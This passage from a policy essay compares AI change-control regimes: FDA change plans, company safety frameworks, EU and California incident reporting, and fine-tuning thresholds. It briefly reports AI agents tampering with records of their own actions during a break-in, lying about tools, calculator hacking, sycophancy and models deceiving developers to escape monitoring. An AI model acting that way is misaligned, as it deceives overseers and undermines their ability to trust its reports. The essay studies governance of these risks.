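For the assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change. In slides for a January 2025 webinar, the FDA also asks how the changes affect one another and what they all do together. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why this matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

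The version the company compares each update with also matters. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a hospital alarm wants to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The share of emergencies the updated alarm detects must stay within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and each update loses 1.5. If the maker compared each update with the one before, five updates could pass in a row, and the share of emergencies detected would fall by 7.5 points. If the maker compared each update with the original, the second would fail because the total loss would be three points.

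The company itself decides whether a change fits the plan, and it keeps the test results in its own records. But if it departs from the plan, the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped.

### Adding a new X-ray machine

Another of the FDA's examples is software that reads chest X-rays of patients with feeding tubes. A tube that ends up in a lung can kill, so the software moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its maker has tested it only with certain X-ray machines and wants to add others.

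Suppose the original software finds 92% of misplaced tubes, and the plan allows the maker to add machines that produce the same kind of image. The maker must collect images from several hospitals, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on images from other patients. To pass, the maker must show with 95% confidence that the software finds at least 89% of misplaced tubes in images from the new machine. The plan also limits false alarms, because software that flagged every image would find every misplaced tube. The maker must then repeat the test on images from the old machines, since retraining could have made the software worse at reading them.

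In a test with 400 misplaced tubes, the retrained software finds 372, or 93%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/400), about 2.5 points, so the true figure is probably above 90.5% and the update passes. If the maker had tested only 100 misplaced tubes and found 93, the margin would be 5 points, so the true figure could be as low as 88% and the update would fail.

The maker then discovers that it can train the software on the same images to recognise a collapsed lung, and that this works just as well. It still has to apply again, because the plan did not include this use. The FDA applies the same limit to an app that helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its maker can add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but it must apply again before offering the app directly to patients.

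Companies have used such plans. Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, received a new model under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the update had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, and that no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

Few companies use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public records for 72% of the plans covered all four elements that the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the assessment and a way of notifying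 users. The other plans may also contain all four, with some elements left out only of the public version.

Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. Makers with little experience had also obtained plans, so the process is probably not too hard for newcomers. Some makers may not need a plan, since it covers only changes significant enough to require a new application. Others may not know two years ahead what they will want to change.

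Even a good plan relies on tests done before release. In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use. The agency noted that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, 2025).

### Why the plan does not fit a general assistant

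The X-ray plan works because the software does one task and each image has a right answer. The maker can count the mistakes and compare the total with a number it chose in advance.

The developer of a general assistant could list some likely changes, such as a new model or a calendar tool. But it couldn't write an adequate protocol, because the protocol would need a pass mark for every use the change might affect, including uses nobody has thought of. Tools make this harder because an assistant can combine them. Ten tools allow 1,023 combinations of one or more, and an eleventh raises that to 2,047.

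The FDA's limits would also exclude much of what AI companies do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Chatbot companies routinely replace the model in an update, and people find new uses for chatbots without seeking approval.

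The EU's AI Act has a looser version of the same idea, making an exception for changes that the provider assessed in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

A developer could still use a fixed pass mark. For example, it could promise to replay recent conversations before every update and delay the release if any known misbehaviour became 50% more common. Applied to OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, this rule would have flagged the rise in lying about tools but missed the rise in calculator hacking, which the simulation did not predict. The rule would therefore be a useful check on known faults, but much weaker than the X-ray test.

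### When companies test again

Other rules deal with changes as they happen. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which name the most dangerous abilities a model might have and describe what the company will do if it finds them. Some frameworks also state when the company will repeat its tests.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment when a model's effective computing power (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compares this with other companies' policies. It reports that the South Korean company Naver tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, and that Microsoft tests at least every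 six months. Seven of the twelve companies it assessed scored 10% or less for how clearly they committed to a schedule.

These triggers are easy to check, but a lot can change between tests. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so a six-month interval could include two or three. A coding harness with 10 to 18 releases a week would have 260 to 468 in six months. The company also chooses what to test for. A new round of tests for biological weapons risks would not have revealed that GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

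The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has broader triggers. A company that signs it agrees to run lighter tests at points it defines itself, for instance by time, computing or number of users. It must also update its safety report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident with a similar model. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months, even without another trigger.

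Unlike a computing threshold, these triggers could cover a new tool that needed no training. But the company makes the first judgement about whether its safety case still holds, and the EU's AI Office may learn of a change only if the company thinks it matters. The code also concerns large-scale risks, four of which every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other large-scale risks too, but an assistant that starts ranking job applicants would probably not count as one.

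### What companies promise about new risks

Repeating tests for known dangers does not reveal unknown ones. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

Companies did especially badly on new risks. None committed to a process for finding unfamiliar kinds of risk before release, and all scored 10% or less. Nine of the twelve also scored 10% or less for having a process to identify new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored highest on this, at 50%. Meta described regular workshops on possible threats and said it might add entirely new kinds of risk to its assessments. But its process for adding them starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, which could be too late for a model that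 makes one difficult step much easier.

The scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document. For example, OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for unknown failures, but such work earns credit only if the framework commits the company to it. A company can also break a promise that scored well. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The finding on new risks is still convincing because it depends on nearly all the companies omitting something, not on small differences between scores.

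Some of the frameworks have since changed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company released version 3 in February 2026. The new version aims for "more realistic unilateral commitments", according to text reproduced in *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares old and new frameworks. Anthropic removed a commitment to delete a model's weights as a last resort if it could not protect them. It announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one.

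Anthropic had also promised that if a model needed stronger security, the company would not train others as capable until that security was in place. Outsiders could have recognised a breach of that promise fairly easily. The standard in the newer text is "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", and people can disagree about what makes an argument strong.

Anthropic may have good reasons for the change. A company that stops alone while its rivals continue may not make the world much safer, and a promise it would abandon under pressure gives the public false confidence. But the removed commitment shows that a framework, like a model, can change after release, and that readers can't learn how it changed from the announcement alone.

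### Legal duties to report incidents

Public incident databases rely mostly on press reports, whereas governments can require companies to report events that nobody else knows about. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

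| Event | Rule | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU code | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | EU code | 5 days |
| Death of a person | EU code | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | EU code | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident | California | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California | 24 hours |

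California defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over a model. The only other incidents it covers are those in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

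Under these definitions, most of the harm from Grok's image editing would not count in California, since sexual images of strangers are neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. In the EU, they could count as serious harm to fundamental rights. The EU code could also require a company to report a death after long conversations with its chatbot if the company thinks the model probably contributed. California probably would not require a report, because the chatbot was under its developer's control.

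The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. It injured nobody, but some of OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents were deceiving the developer or only an automatic grader, and whether their behavior showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The case also shows that a short deadline does not guarantee an early report, because the time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement through an alert only on 19 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 24 July, about twelve days after the break-in. A company that monitored less would have even longer to report.

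In both places the company first decides whether an event qualifies. California also lets the public report incidents, so the state may learn of events that a company left out. But the state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Another developer whose system has the same fault might wait a year for a warning that is too general to use.

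### Combining computing with a scan of consequences

Incident reports come after harm, but another proposal tries to identify dangerous modifications earlier. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the European Commission's suggested threshold for becoming a provider, a third of the original training compute, is clear but misses too many modifications. A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour, and adding a system prompt or a new source of documents uses no training compute.

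They considered treating every modification as substantial until tests showed otherwise. This would fit the purpose of the Act, but many small companies could not afford the tests. They instead kept the threshold and added a consequence scan, in which the company lists how the modified model could fail and how bad the results would be. The method comes from engineering, where teams rate each possible failure by how severe, likely and easy to notice it is. A company becomes a provider if it exceeds the threshold or the scan finds a major new risk.

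Suppose the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train and a company fine-tunes it with 10²⁰, or 0.001% as many. The threshold alone would exempt the company no matter what data it used, whereas the result of the combined test also depends on the data. The table applies this test to examples from Hacker and Holweg.

| Modification | More than a third of the computing? | Major new risk in the scan? | New provider? |
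|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up documents in an ordinary company archive | Not applicable | No | No |
| Looking up documents from a nuclear oversight agency | Not applicable | Probably | Probably |
| Light fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | No | No | No |
| Light fine-tuning on news reports about named people | No | Yes, false accusations | Yes |
| A system prompt that asks for hate speech | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

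Hacker and Holweg deliberately leave out some dangerous cases. For example, a factory's AI assistant might take repair instructions from an outdated manual, and a worker might be injured as a result. Tests of the model could miss this, because they would compare its answers with the same manual and find them correct. Hacker and Holweg would leave such cases to liability law, which gives the factory a reason to choose the right manual.

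The scan can find only consequences that somebody can imagine. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to rely on computing alone, but a scan might have missed it too. Someone who fine-tunes a model on insecure code would expect it to write more insecure code, not to show the wider misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found. A company would need to test the modified model on unrelated questions to find such effects.

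The company also performs the scan itself, and finding a major risk would give it expensive new duties. Hacker and Holweg write that firms "will – and should" arrange their work to avoid becoming providers. That is sensible advice for a business, but a business that follows it is a poor judge of its own modification. Their other proposals would help somewhat. They want a public database of models and modifications, and they recommend keeping an unmodified copy of the model. If the copy handles a request safely and the modified version does not, the modification is the likely cause.

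### Changing the usage policy

Companies can respond to misuse faster than legislators can, by changing their usage policies, the rules that customers accept. When investigators find a new kind of misuse, the company alone decides whether an existing rule forbids it and, if none does, what a new rule should say. It then announces the new rule and adapts the classifiers that enforce it.

In April 2025, Anthropic published a report on malicious uses of Claude. On 15 August it announced that, because of the risks of agents, its revised policy would expressly ban breaking into computers and networks. The revision took effect on 15 September, around the time the company noticed the Chinese espionage campaign. A written rule mainly shows honest customers where the limits are and gives the company clear grounds to close an account, and was never likely to stop spies. OpenAI found with GPT-3 that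 it responded more slowly to misuse when it had no clear policy.

Changing a policy does not help if the existing one already prohibited the misuse. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people well before Grok's image editing was released. The improvement in January 2026 came from restrictions in the product.

Usage policies also tend to miss harm that breaks no rule, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot. Developers of open-weight models can attach new terms to the next release, but people who already have a copy will usually remain under the old terms, and those who intend harm will ignore both.

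### The costs of flexible rules

Requiring approval for every change can delay repairs. The FDA aims to decide on a typical application for a moderate-risk device within 90 days of review time. OpenAI removed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy with a new system prompt on the night it decided to act. If it had needed to wait 90 days for approval, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using the faulty version. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a paper from a surgeons' society, similarly warns that without good change control plans, reviews could delay improvements for patients.

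This is a strong argument for letting companies return at once to an earlier approved version, since they have already tested it. It is weaker for new repairs, since xAI's instructions to make Grok more engaging and the GPT-4o update were also meant as improvements. A reasonable compromise would let a company make an urgent repair immediately, but require it to notify the regulator the same day and finish the usual tests within a few weeks.

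Testing also takes a larger share of small companies' revenue. Suppose a full set of tests costs $200,000 and a company needs it four times a year. The total of $800,000 is 0.08% of $1 billion in annual revenue, but 40% of $2 million. A small company might then update less often, even when the new version is safer, or buy a finished product from a large competitor.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does by applying many of its duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company can build a dangerous product on a powerful model. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler paperwork for small firms while keeping them fully liable for harm. They also want the original developer to do the general tests, so that a thousand customers don't have to repeat them. Their proposal seems fairer than a complete exemption, although the small company would still have to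 test its own modification.

The most serious drawback is that companies can end up judging themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also let the companies consider what competitors do, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own rules. xAI's draft framework included specific limits for dangerous abilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests.

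Some flexibility is unavoidable, because nobody can write exact thresholds for abilities that do not exist yet. Outside checks could make this flexibility less risky, but few companies accept strong ones. Seven of the twelve companies had no internal audit of their risk management, and Anthropic's outside reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

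California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives companies a stronger reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make fewer of them. The law partly counters this by requiring developers to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. A company that quietly drops a commitment could therefore break the law even if it never violated the commitment. However, the company itself first decides which changes are material.
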